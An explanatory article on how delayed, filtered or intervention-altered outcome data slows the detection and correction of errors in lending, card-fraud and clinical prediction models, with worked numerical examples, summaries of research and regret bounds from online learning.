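# Feedback latency and the correction of automated decision systems: how late or filtered outcomes weaken oversight

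## What is feedback latency, and why does correcting a system depend on it?

An automated decision system is software that uses patterns in past records to decide individual cases, or to advise the person who decides them. Banks use such systems to approve loans, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will deteriorate. Feedback latency is the time between one of these decisions and the moment its outcome reaches someone able to correct the system. It matters because a loan that the borrower will repay looks the same on the day of approval as one that the borrower won't. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) separates the prediction (this applicant has a 5% chance of defaulting) from the decision and the outcome. It argues that developers benchmark most of these systems on predictive accuracy, and that nothing requires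 the systems to produce good outcomes once they are in use.

### From one loan to a correction

Suppose a lender approves a three-year loan on 1 March 2025 because its scoring model puts the chance of default at 5%, below the lender's cutoff of 6%. The borrower lives on seasonal work. Six things have to happen before this loan can help correct the model.

1. The outcome occurs. The borrower misses the payment due on 1 November 2025 and pays nothing after that.
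2. The lender records it. Its rule is to class every loan as good or bad at the age of twelve months, and as bad if the borrower has fallen 90 days behind by then. The entry "bad" therefore dates from 1 March 2026.
3. The record reaches the people who run the model. The collections department sends them a file once a quarter, and this one arrives in early April.
4. An analyst links the record to the decision: to the application of March 2025, the score, and the version of the model that produced the score. Without that link the lender knows that a customer defaulted but not what the model had predicted.
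5. Someone recognises a pattern. In July, with a second quarterly file, the analyst sees that seasonal workers default more often than the model predicts.
6. The lender changes the system. It retrains the model, checks the new version and puts it into service in October 2026.

The outcome is what happened to the loan. The label, "bad", is the lender's record of that outcome, and it can be late, missing or wrong even when the outcome is plain. The lender assigns the label after twelve months, a period called the performance window. The window is fixed because a loan can go bad in its fourth month, when it is still too early to know that any loan is good. A lender that counted results as they came in would at first see almost nothing but defaults.

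Feedback latency in this example is about thirteen months, from March 2025 to April 2026. Researchers who study data streams, in which cases arrive continuously, use a related term, verification latency. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as V = T(y) − T(x), where T(x) is the time at which the details of a case become available and T(y) is the time at which its label does. Feedback latency can be longer, since a label may stay in the collections department for weeks before anyone who can change the model sees it.

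Meanwhile, the model keeps scoring applicants. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, uses "blind period" for the time when a system keeps making decisions while the outcomes of its recent ones are still unknown, and regards it as permanent in fields such as lending. One label doesn't end the blind period, because when the April file comes in, the lender learns the outcomes of its March 2025 loans but not of the loans it has made since. With a twelve-month window and quarterly files, the lender always lacks labels for its latest twelve to fifteen months of loans.

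The correction came nineteen months after the decision, and the last six of those months passed after the outcome had reached the right people. Much research on when to retrain a model leaves out this last delay. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly treat an update as taking effect as soon as someone decides on it, whereas in practice the outdated model stays in use until the new one is ready. Banks have particular reason to be slow because they put software through strict quality checks and manual validation. *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, by Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, including three co-authors at the bank BGL BNP Paribas, examines such delays.

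All of this assumes that the outcome comes back eventually. Feedback is filtered when only a non-random part of the outcome information gets through. The lender found out about the seasonal worker because it lent the money, but an applicant it refused leaves no repayment record, a gap that researchers call selective labels. Gomes and colleagues include labels that never arrive in their formula by setting V to infinity. This notation can make a missing label seem like a very late one, but the two need different remedies. Waiting solves the problem of late labels, but if refused applicants have no labels, another five years of data will only make the lender's figure more exact for the people it approves. It will still have no figure for those it refuses. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that in lending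 and medical screening the model's own decisions determine which cases anyone can check, so a test on those cases alone can mislead.

A lender that does not want to wait a year can check whether the borrower made the first payment on time. This is a proxy, a quickly available measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. *Mind the Gap* describes the use of proxies at Meta, where several systems predict which customers will fail to pay. The true labels arrive weeks or months after the prediction, when customers' behavior may have changed, so the developers build provisional labels from what customers do shortly after the transaction. They accept some noise in exchange for fresher labels.

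### The same labels train the model and test it

Developers build a scoring model with a training procedure that adjusts it until its predictions match the labels of past cases as closely as possible. They then test the model by comparing its predictions with the labels of other cases that they had set aside. *Closing the Loop* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes this process for a loan. Once the lender observes the outcome, it can add the applicant's details and the label to the data set it uses to retrain and re-evaluate the model.

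A fault in the labels therefore affects both the model and the test of it. Suppose 50 out of every 1,000 borrowers default, but the lender sells 20 of the bad debts to a collection agency and its software files those accounts as "closed", which the labelling rule counts as good. The labels now show a default rate of 3%. A model fitted to them will predict about 3%, and a test on other loans from the same software will also show about 3%, so the model will appear accurate even though its forecast is 40% too low. Testing on more loans from the same records cannot expose the error, but a comparison with outside evidence, such as the cash the lender received, could.

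*Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026), a paper from Mastercard, describes how this happens in card payments. A cardholder forgets a purchase and disputes it, so a legitimate payment is labelled as fraud. If forgotten purchases share a feature, such as an unfamiliar merchant name on the statement, a model fitted to those labels will flag more of these purchases, and the test will count each flag as a success.

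### Timeliness and directness

The quality of feedback depends on two separate things, timeliness and directness. Timeliness is how soon the feedback arrives. Directness is whether it records the outcome itself, a substitute, or somebody's report of the outcome. Quick feedback is often indirect, and people can easily mistake a fast, plentiful signal for a good one.

Feedback on card fraud is moderately slow and depends largely on someone reporting the fraud. The usual label is a chargeback, the reversal of a payment after the cardholder disputes it. In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the delay at the payments company Ant International. Of the fraud labels for payments made in April and May 2026, about 66% arrived within 30 days, 86% within 60 and 94% within 90, and it took 135 days to collect 99%. These percentages count only labels that had arrived by 26 October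 2026. They leave out fraud that surfaced later or was never reported, so the true percentages are somewhat lower.

A small part of fraud feedback is faster and more direct. According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), an investigator may check a detection system's alert within minutes or after several days, depending on the risk. Investigators can check only a limited number of alerts. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that for every payment without an alert, the company depends on customers to report what they did not buy, and that some customers rarely read their statements. Reading habits affect the delay. In a survey of victims, *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024) found that 75 had discovered the fraud on a statement and 53 through a notification, and that those notified had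 discovered it sooner.

Feedback in consumer credit is slower but more direct. The lender's own accounts show whether the borrower paid, so nobody has to notice a problem or complain. However, a borrower needs time to default. Solozobov puts the delay at days to months after the decision, a broad range that covers fraud detection, credit scoring and clinical risk together. A lender with a fixed performance window has to wait for it to close.

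Recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows to each user, are the opposite case. A click enters the log immediately, but it is only a proxy for what the operator wants to know, which is whether the user was glad of the recommendation, perhaps a week later. The latency of the proxy is close to zero, while the latency of the real outcome may be infinite, since in most cases nobody ever asks the user.

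In medical prognosis, feedback is slow, and its directness depends on the question. Solozobov, relying on earlier literature, gives delays of months or years for clinical outcomes. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests delays of a week, a month and a year, and calls a year arguably the most realistic for mental health. These are general statements about the field, so they deserve less weight than Ant International's counts. Death is a direct outcome, but judging whether a depression has lifted depends on a patient's answers or a clinician's note. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a doctor acts on a poor prognosis and the patient recovers, the record shows a wrong prediction, even though it may have been useful. Pagan and colleagues describe the same effect in lending, where a high interest rate, set because the applicant seemed risky, makes default more likely.

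### A wrong decision and a systematic error

The loan of March 2025 was a false approval, meaning that the lender approved a case that turned out badly. In a false refusal, the lender refuses a case that would have turned out well. Neither is evidence of a fault in the model. If a model correctly gives each of twenty applicants a 5% chance of default, on average one of them will default.

A systematic error is a fault that makes a system wrong in the same direction for a whole group of cases. In the example, the true default rate among seasonal workers is 8%, the model predicts 5%, and the lender's limit is 6%, so the lender approves people whom its own rule would exclude. No single file shows this, so an auditor could read the March 2025 application line by line and find every figure correct.

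It takes a count to find the error, and the count has to be large. Suppose the lender makes 250 loans a month to seasonal workers. The April 2026 file covers the loans of one month and shows 20 defaults where the model implied 12 or 13. Luck alone would produce a gap of that size about three times in a hundred, and a lender that compares forty groups of borrowers should expect to see one such gap somewhere even if its model is perfect. The July file brings the total to 1,000 loans and 80 defaults, against an expected 50. The standard deviation of that expected number is about 7, so the excess is more than four standard deviations, and luck would produce it less than once in a thousand tries. (The calculation assumes that borrowers default independently of one another. When a bad season hits a whole region they do not, and the lender needs a wider margin.)

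A systematic error takes longer to detect than a single label takes to arrive, because the lender needs enough labels to identify it, and labels for a small group of borrowers accumulate slowly. By October 2026, when the new model goes into service, the old one has approved about 4,750 seasonal workers based on the same mistaken estimate.

Studies of model failure in lending follow the same logic and check loans by year of issue. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares predictions with outcomes for all loans issued in each year from 2010 to 2018, and applies any resulting change only to later years. Even this careful design makes outcomes available sooner than they would be in practice. The model for 2015 learns from the outcomes of loans issued up to the end of 2014, but a real lender in January 2015 would not yet know how the December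 loans had turned out.

### Covariate drift and concept drift

The model might have been inaccurate for seasonal workers from the start. Often, though, a model is accurate when the lender installs it and becomes inaccurate later because conditions change. Covariate drift is a change in the mix of cases a system receives, written P(x), where x is the details of a case. Concept drift is a change in how cases of the same kind turn out, written P(y | x), the probability of outcome y given those details. Some papers, including *An Evolving Population Approach to Data-Stream Classification with Extreme Verification Latency* (2023), call the first virtual drift and the second real drift.

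Suppose a lender makes 80% of its loans to customers with a long credit history, who default at a rate of 4%, and 20% to customers with a short history, who default at a rate of 9%. The overall default rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%.

Covariate drift would occur if the lender launched a phone app that attracted younger people, until half its customers had a short history. Each group would repay exactly as before, but the overall default rate would rise to 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 9% = 6.5%.

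Concept drift would occur if the mix stayed at 80 to 20 but rents rose sharply, leaving people with the same income and history less money for repayments. If the rates rose to 5.5% and 10.5%, the overall rate would again be 0.8 × 5.5% + 0.2 × 10.5% = 6.5%.

The overall figure is the same in both cases, but only under concept drift has the model become wrong about any borrower. Prati and de Faria warn that automatic monitoring can confuse the two. Common measures such as accuracy change when the share of bad outcomes changes, even if the relation between borrowers' details and outcomes stays the same, so alarms based on these measures can be false. To tell the two situations apart, the lender has to compare predicted and actual defaults within each group.

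Covariate drift and concept drift also become visible at different times. The lender can see that its applicants are getting younger from the applications alone, on the day they arrive, and can immediately check whether the model was trained on enough short histories to judge them well. If it was not, covariate drift does harm too, because the old estimate for that group was never reliable. The rise in rents does not show up in the applications. Solozobov lists concept drift as the kind that an operator can observe only with outcome labels, and a lender with a twelve-month window will receive the first of those a year after the rents went up.

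## Where is outcome information delayed or lost on its way back?

The lender in the example had to wait a year for labels, but it received one for every loan it made. A card payment network can lose labels at several points, which Dhama, who described the forgotten purchase, lists in order. A model can learn from a fraud only if the card's issuer approves the payment, someone reports the fraud, the report arrives before the next round of training, and whoever files it chooses the right category.

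When a bank declines a payment, the cardholder has no charge to dispute, so a blocked thief and a wrongly refused customer leave the same record. This is the problem of selective labels, which also arises with refused loan applicants and in medicine. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained models on heart patients whom doctors had chosen for an invasive test. The models ranked untested patients by risk worse than chance, at least when judged against a rough substitute for the missing diagnosis.

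A fraudulent purchase that the system approves may never be reported. The cardholder may not notice it, the bank may lack the staff to file a report, or the amount may fall below the bank's threshold for reporting. Some reports arrive late because the purchase was international, the bank is slow, or the merchant contests the chargeback. Others are wrong, such as when a bank treats a real fraud as a merchant's mistake.

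### Ten thousand frauds and 2,300 correct labels

Dhama illustrates how these losses combine, using hypothetical figures for a network that handles a million payments a month, 10,000 of them fraudulent. The figures are not estimates of the losses at Mastercard or anywhere else.

| What happens | Frauds lost | Frauds left |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals attempt the payments | – | 10,000 |
| The bank declines some of them | 4,000 | 6,000 |
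| Nobody reports some of the rest | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Some reports miss the training date | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Some labels are wrong | about 200 | about 2,300 |

An analyst who relied on these labels would count between 2,300 and 2,500 frauds per million payments, depending on how they treated the miscoded cases. Dhama puts the apparent fraud rate at about 0.24%, compared with a true rate of 1%. Part of the gap is fraud that the bank stopped before anyone lost money. But the labels also miss more than half of the 6,000 frauds that got through.

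The losses at each stage compound. In the example, 60% of frauds pass the approval stage, two thirds of those lead to a report, and 62.5% of the reports arrive in time, so only 25% of frauds (0.6 × 0.667 × 0.625) produce a label in time. Improving one stage therefore helps only as far as the others allow. If the banks reported every fraud they had approved, 3,750 of the 10,000 frauds would produce labels in time, up from 2,500.

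Waiting would recover only the 1,500 late reports, giving the network 4,000 labels, some miscoded, and an apparent fraud rate of about 0.4%. It would never observe the other 6,000 frauds, and Dhama proves that the error from taking the observed labels at face value does not disappear as the sample grows. The observed frauds also come disproportionately from diligent banks and from kinds of fraud that people recognise and report quickly. A new model trained only on approved payments would have few examples of the frauds that the old model blocks best, so it could start approving them.

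The example covers only true frauds, so it leaves out legitimate payments that are wrongly labeled as fraud. The other 990,000 payments are legitimate. If cardholders mistakenly disputed one in a thousand of them, 990 false labels would enter the data and make up about 30% of all fraud labels. The apparent fraud rate would rise to 0.33%, which is closer to the true rate even though the labels would be less accurate.

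### Why unequal delay is a filter

The late reports in the table do eventually arrive, but they can skew the sample as well as shrink it if some kinds of fraud take longer to surface than others. Dhama argues that the delay varies with the bank, the type of merchant, the country and the type of fraud.

Suppose two banks process the same number of payments in March, and customers of each bank eventually report 1,000 of them as fraud. When the network trains its model, 900 reports have arrived from the faster bank and 300 from the slower one. A payment without a report counts as legitimate, so fraud appears three times as common at the faster bank, and the model learns to treat the slower bank's cards as less risky. Dhama notes that criminals can exploit this by attacking where reports arrive slowest.

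A year later the March data will be complete and the two banks will look alike. But a fraud model needs recent data to keep up with new schemes, and the most recent months always have this skew. Although every missing label will eventually arrive, the labels available on any given day are a non-random selection, so the feedback is filtered as well as late.

The network can correct this distortion because older months show how quickly each bank usually reports. If 30% of the slower bank's labels normally arrive by the training date, the network can count each of them as 1 / 0.3 = 3.3 frauds and recover the total of 1,000. The method fails if frauds reported late differ from those reported early in ways the network can't observe. It is also unstable when very few labels arrive in time. At 1%, each label would count as 100 frauds, so a few chance reports would change the total substantially.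 For small banks, Dhama therefore moves the estimates of the share that arrives on time toward those of the wider network. Weighting can't help with a kind of payment that the bank always declines, because those payments produce no labels.

Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, measured the effect of unequal delay in the records of 5.3 million adult patients at US primary care practices. The delayed information was the patient's race or ethnicity, not an outcome, but the problem has the same form because anyone comparing the health of racial groups must leave out patients whose race is not yet on file. About 73% of the patients had some delay, and more than half had a delay of at least 60 days.

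The researchers, from Stanford, Cornell and MIT, reconstructed the data an analyst would have had at the end of the first quarter of 2018, when the files gave the race of 59% of the 1.78 million patients in the comparison. They estimated how common each condition or test was in each racial group, then repeated the calculation as more patients' race was recorded. They kept the quarter's health data fixed so that only the late race entries could change the results. The first estimates were off by 2.15 percentage points on average. Most were too low, because patients with late entries were older and less healthy and visited the doctor more often.

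Some comparisons between groups also changed. In Arkansas, Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients at first seemed to have almost the same rate of high blood pressure, but the complete records showed a gap of more than 5 points. Guessing the missing entries from patients' names and addresses, a common remedy, did not significantly reduce such errors across all the health measures. After three years the average error had fallen below 0.1 points, partly because the researchers had excluded about 900,000 patients whose race never reached the file in usable form. An analyst working with all the patients would have faced the same delay and would never have had usable race data for those 900,000.

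### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A label can also mislead when it arrives promptly and in the right category, because someone has acted on the prediction. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats this problem separately from selective labels and measurement error.

Suppose hospital software raises an alert for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment, and misses another 10 who will deteriorate. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations. The records now contain 10 deteriorations after 100 alerts, so 90 of the alerts look false when only 60 were. The share of deteriorations that the software caught appears to drop from 40 out of 50 to 10 out of 20, even though the software is as accurate as before and the doctors used it well.

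Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect on a published model that makes predictions from hospital records. They marked a random share of the patients whom the model had flagged but nobody had treated as treated. They then changed a share of the bad outcomes in this group to good ones, as if the treatment had worked, and scored the model's original predictions against the altered records. Measured accuracy fell substantially as the two shares approached 100%. In separate simulations, when the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured share of bad outcomes that the model caught was off by about 40% of its true value. Because the treatments were simulated, the study shows how large the distortion can become, but its size on a real ward depends on how often doctors act on alerts and how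 well the treatment works.

Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, explain why testing a model only on untreated patients can fail. Hospitals often assign extra care by a fixed rule, such as a risk score above 10, so the untreated patients are those with low scores. Accuracy among them is a poor guide to accuracy among high-risk patients. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who receives the care.

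Another suggestion is to change what the model predicts. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* proposes that predicting alerts that call for treatment may be more useful than predicting a deterioration that the treatment then averts. A successful treatment would no longer erase the label. But such a label can record clinicians' decisions, which may be mistaken. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) describes this difficulty with a model that predicts hospital admission. Staff may order laboratory tests because they already expect to admit the patient, so a model given the test data may partly learn what staff intend to do.

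Acting on a prediction can also make it come true, and this is harder to notice because the model then looks accurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A model estimates a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients whose estimated chance is at least 10%. Transplant patients therefore stop receiving it, and more of them die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the estimate drops to 0%.

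A team monitoring that model would find its forecasts confirmed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* works out the conditions under which a model does harm and yet still reliably separates high-risk from low-risk patients once the hospital starts using it. It also finds that a decline in this ability can be a sign that the model is helping, as in the ward example. A hospital therefore can't tell from the accuracy figure alone whether a model is helping.

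Clinical evidence on self-fulfilling predictions comes from cardiac arrest treatment, where doctors make most of the forecasts. Many patients remain in a coma after resuscitation. If doctors expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then seems to confirm their forecast.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at a single centre in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022. For 1,431 of them, nobody could know whether they might have recovered, because 867 died after life support was withdrawn for a poor neurological prognosis and 564 died of organ failure or another arrest. Three or four specialists from an international panel of 38 reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 63.8% of the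 cases at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all of them did.

The specialists gave opinions about events that never happened, and they knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. If each of the 913 patients behind the 63.8% had exactly a 1% chance, about nine would have recovered. The specialists unanimously put the chance at 5% or more in only 70 cases. The study is therefore weak evidence that many of these patients would have lived, but much stronger evidence against recording all 1,431 deaths as proof that recovery was impossible, because the specialists unanimously put the chance below 1% in only 36% of them.

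In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after the arrest and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. A single warning sign sometimes wrongly pointed to a poor outcome. Of the 29 patients who did well and whose reflexes doctors had tested in the first week, five had shown no pupil or corneal reflexes. But no patient with two or more warning signs within 14 days had a good outcome.

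That result gives some support to doctors who wait and combine several tests, but the sample is small. At most 33 patients could have produced a false alarm, and even if the real false-alarm rate were 9%, a group of 33 would show none about one time in twenty. Goetze and colleagues also say they can't fully rule out a self-fulfilling effect.

Developers who train software on such records must decide how to handle the unknown outcomes. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the specialists' estimates to examine this choice in 2,497 patients, 1,429 of whom had no usable outcome. If developers label all the unknown cases as failures to recover, the model largely learns when doctors stopped treatment. If they leave those cases out, they can't test the model on them. Shen and colleagues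 found that models with similar scores on the known cases could give substantially different probabilities for the unknown ones. When they trained their own model to agree more closely with the specialists about the unknown cases, it generally became less accurate on the known ones.

### From a known fault to a working fix

The organisation adds further delay after usable outcomes reach the right people. If the lender trained the model it released in October 2026 on the July file, the newest loans in the training data dated from June 2025 and were sixteen months old at release.

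Some of the delay occurs because no one is checking the outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that clinicians often check clinical models by calculating average performance by hand, at irregular intervals. By the time they notice a decline, patients may already have suffered significant harm. An average can also hide a failure in one group of patients.

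Testing the repair also takes time. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a randomised trial of a prognostic model can take several years, during which patients and treatments may change so much that the model needs adjusting and retesting. They also warn that frequent updates can introduce new biases if nobody evaluates them carefully. If a hospital retrains its alert software on patients whom earlier alerts saved, without accounting for their treatment, the software will rate such patients as low risk. The new version would flag fewer of them, and fewer would get treatment in time. Ansari and colleagues note that hospitals may update or abandon a working model if they misread its apparent decline.

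Updates that add data can also be unsafe. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* simulated updates using past records from two American academic hospitals, where the additions that mattered were laboratory results. Some updated models missed patients whom an alert should have identified. The study did not establish that any patient would have come to harm, but a hospital would want to find missed alerts like these before releasing an update.

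None of these works measures how long a hospital or a bank takes to deploy a repair after recognising a fault, but the operator has more control over this interval than over the wait for outcomes. A lender can't make borrowers default sooner, but it can prepare its tests in advance. It can also act before the new model is ready, for instance by sending every application from a seasonal worker to a loan officer from 1 August 2026. In the example, loan officers would then have decided the last 500 or so applications that the faulty model approved. The lender would already have made the other 4,250 loans, most of them before the first file arrived.

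## How much does delay alone cost?

The lender in the earlier example made most of its mispriced loans to seasonal workers before any outcome reached its analysts. To isolate the cost of lateness, assume that every outcome eventually arrives, that the lender records each one correctly, and that it acts on the day it learns something. (The last assumption leaves aside how people respond to late news.)

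### A default rate that rises from 4% to 6%

A larger lender issues 2,000 loans at the start of each month. For years, 4% of its borrowers have defaulted within twelve months. Then conditions change, and from month 1 onward, 6% of each monthly cohort of loans will default. The lender's model still predicts 4%.

The first affected cohort completes its twelve months at the end of month 12. By then the lender has issued 24,000 loans on the old terms. It expected 960 defaults from them and will get about 1,440. Many of the 480 extra defaults have not happened yet, but the lender can no longer prevent them by refusing the loans.

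One cohort's outcomes are enough for the lender to detect the change. At the old rate, 2,000 loans should produce 80 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 9. The first affected cohort produces about 120, more than four standard deviations higher. If the lender could have learned each loan's outcome on the day it issued the loan, it would have spotted the problem after that cohort, with 40 excess defaults. Because of the delay, it issued eleven more cohorts, which produced another 440.

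The expected number of excess defaults is the number of loans per month times the rise in the default rate times the number of months before the lender reacts, or 2,000 × 0.02 × 12 = 480. If the lender's volume grew by 10% a month, it would issue about 42,800 loans in those twelve months and could expect about 855 excess defaults from them instead of 480.

A small lender has to wait longer because each monthly cohort has too few loans to provide firm evidence, just as one file had too few cases to confirm the error with seasonal workers. With 200 loans a month, it would need about six cohorts for reasonably firm evidence, and the sixth matures at the end of month 17.

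Both lenders could react sooner by counting early defaults. If a fifth of a cohort's defaults usually appear in its first three months, the larger lender's first affected cohort would show 24 early defaults instead of the usual 16. The standard deviation is 4, so a lender that checked every month would see a gap that large by chance about once every two years. Three cohorts together would show 72 instead of 48, with a standard deviation of about 7, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The third cohort is three months old at the end of month 5, when the lender has issued 10,000 loans and committed itself to 200 excess defaults instead of 480.

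This shortcut assumes that the early share of defaults stays at a fifth. If the twelve-month rate were still 4% but struggling borrowers defaulted sooner, so that 30% of defaults came early, the three cohorts would also have 72 early defaults. The lender would tighten its terms for no reason. If the rate had risen to 6% but only 13% of defaults came early, the count would be about 48 and the lender would see nothing wrong. The lender can't check which of these has happened until the cohorts mature.

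### Why delay adds a cost in one setting and multiplies it in another

In this example the default rate rises once and then stays at 6%, so the lender pays for the delay once. Researchers in online learning, the study of algorithms that make a series of decisions and learn from the results, have worked out what delay costs more generally. Their measure is regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss from the best single choice it could have stuck to throughout, judged in hindsight. Over T rounds,

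R(T) = Σ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σ ℓₜ(a),

where aₜ is the choice the learner made in round t and ℓₜ(a) is the loss that choice a would have brought in that round. If a lender lost $5.0 million over ten years while varying its cutoff, and the best fixed cutoff would have lost $4.6 million, its regret is $0.4 million. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

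Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay adds to regret in a stable random environment but multiplies it in an adversarial one. In a stable random environment, the results of each choice vary by chance around a fixed average. An environment is called adversarial, even if there is no actual opponent, when the guarantee has to hold for any sequence of results, including the worst one for the learner.

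A lender choosing between two sets of loan terms shows why the cost is additive in the stable case. One set earns $20 more per loan on average, and the lender needs a certain number of outcomes to tell which. If outcomes take a year to arrive, the lender makes 24,000 more loans in the meantime, at worst all on the inferior terms, so the delay costs at most 24,000 × $20 = $480,000. The better terms stay better, so the lender doesn't bear this cost again. Over twenty years and 480,000 loans, it comes to at most $1 a loan. The general bound is likewise the regret without delay plus a term that grows with the largest number of outcomes outstanding at any one time.

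In the adversarial case, old knowledge can lose its value at any moment. Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On Delayed Prediction of Individual Sequences*, showed that a simple method is optimal when the delay is fixed. Let m be the number of rounds from a decision to the first later decision that can use its outcome. With immediate feedback m is 1, and for a lender that decides monthly and waits a year for outcomes m is 12. The method runs m copies of an ordinary learning algorithm in rotation, so for this lender one copy decides every January, another every February, and so on. Each copy receives the outcome of its last decision before it decides again, but it learns from only a twelfth of the data.

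If one copy without delay would have a regret of at most c√T over T rounds, where c is a constant, each of the m copies has a regret of at most c√(T/m) over its share of the rounds. Their total regret is at most m × c√(T/m) = c√(mT). A twelve-month wait therefore multiplies the bound by √12, or about 3.5. The bound on the average regret per round is c√(m/T), so the lender needs twelve times as many rounds to bring it down to a given level, for example ten years instead of ten months.

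A better method can't avoid this growth. Suppose a coin toss sets the conditions for each block of twelve months. The lender learns nothing about a block until it is over, so the twelve monthly decisions amount to one decision with twelve times as much at stake. Joulani and colleagues extended the rotating method to delays that vary unpredictably by starting a new copy whenever all the existing ones are waiting for an outcome.

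Credit markets lie somewhere between the two cases, since they change, but rarely in the way that would hurt a lender most. When conditions swing widely, low regret does not guarantee good decisions, because regret compares the learner with the best single choice, which may itself be poor.

### When conditions change faster than outcomes arrive

A lender's position between the two cases depends on how long conditions last compared with the wait for outcomes. In a simple model, the economy is either good, with a 4% default rate, or bad, with a 6% rate, and each month it switches with probability p. The chance that today's conditions match those of d months ago is

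½ + ½(1 − 2p)ᵈ.

If p is 1%, conditions last about eight years on average, and outcomes from loans issued a year ago match today's conditions 89% of the time. If p is 5%, conditions last 20 months on average, which is still longer than the one-year wait, but the outcomes match only 64% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss. Cutting the wait to three months would raise that 64% to 86%.

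Late outcomes can be worse than none. If good and bad years alternated, a lender that set its terms by the latest mature cohort would tighten them in every good year and relax them in every bad one. But because its record would be complete, the lender could learn the cycle and forecast the next turn. A record that contained nothing about the applicants it refused would not allow a similar correction.

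Solozobov makes a similar distinction about the evidence overseers rely on. Without drift, late labels only make the evidence older. Drift during the blind period also makes it less reliable in other ways, because the labels describe a relation that may no longer hold.

### Simulations with late labels

Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, compared the delay with the speed of change. They generated six artificial streams of 100,000 cases, each with one change in the middle. The change was gradual in three streams, taking 10,000 cases, and immediate in the other three. Labels arrived 2,500, 10,000 or 20,000 cases late, so the delay was a quarter of the length of the gradual change, equal to it, or twice as long.

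Performance at the moment of decision fell on all six streams as the delay grew, except that one method, which uses recent labels as inputs, briefly improved at the shortest delay. Gradual and immediate changes in the streams had no clearly different effect, which suggests that the speed of change was not the main cause of the drop. Part of the drop probably came from the start of each stream. The models learn only as labels arrive, so at the longest delay they make their first 20,000 predictions without any training. The theory predicts this kind of one-off loss for a stable environment.

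In the study, recomputing each prediction shortly before its label arrived, using what the model had learned in the meantime, recovered most of the loss. At the longest delay, the methods that add examples of the rare class gained about 0.10 to 0.14 on a score that runs from 0 to 1. On real data sets, where the delays were at most 1% of the stream, recomputing helped only where conditions were changing. A better late prediction is useful only if the operator can still change the decision. A bank can freeze an account a week after a suspicious payment, but a lender that has paid out a loan can't take it back because of a new score.

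The artificial streams show the direction of the effect, but a bank can't use them to estimate how much harm a month of delay would do, because that depends on how quickly its own customers change.

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) used a simulation to measure how long delay postpones an alarm. They trained a classifier on a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for a mental health condition. They then simulated people whose condition interfered with their work becoming steadily less likely to seek treatment. The change took place over 20 steps of 500 cases, with each step representing about 1.7 days. An alarm went off when the classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell more than 5 percentage points below its starting level of 78%.

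With instant labels the first alarm came at step 6, and with labels a week late it came at step 10. With labels a month or a year late no alarm came, because the simulation covered only about 35 days. If it had continued, the same alarm would have come at step 24 with a month's delay (18 steps) and at step 225 with a year's delay (219 steps). By step 225 the classifier would have handled more than 110,000 cases.

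Even the alarm at step 6 was weak evidence. Precision measured on 500 cases varies by about 2.5 points by chance, and in this run it recovered for the next three steps before falling again. An operator who waited for confirmation would have acted at about step 11 with instant labels, and four steps later with labels that arrived a week late.

Prati and de Faria ran a simulation that separates the effect of delay from that of filtering. They estimated a model's recall, the share of bad cases it flags, and compared the estimate with the value complete, immediate labels would give. When all labels arrived, but about 25 cases late, the estimate was off by 0.007 on average over 30 runs. When labels arrived at once, but for only about a tenth of the flagged cases, recall appeared 0.431 too low, because the count included all the bad cases the model had missed but few of those it had flagged. The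 average error was still 0.431 when these partial labels also arrived late.

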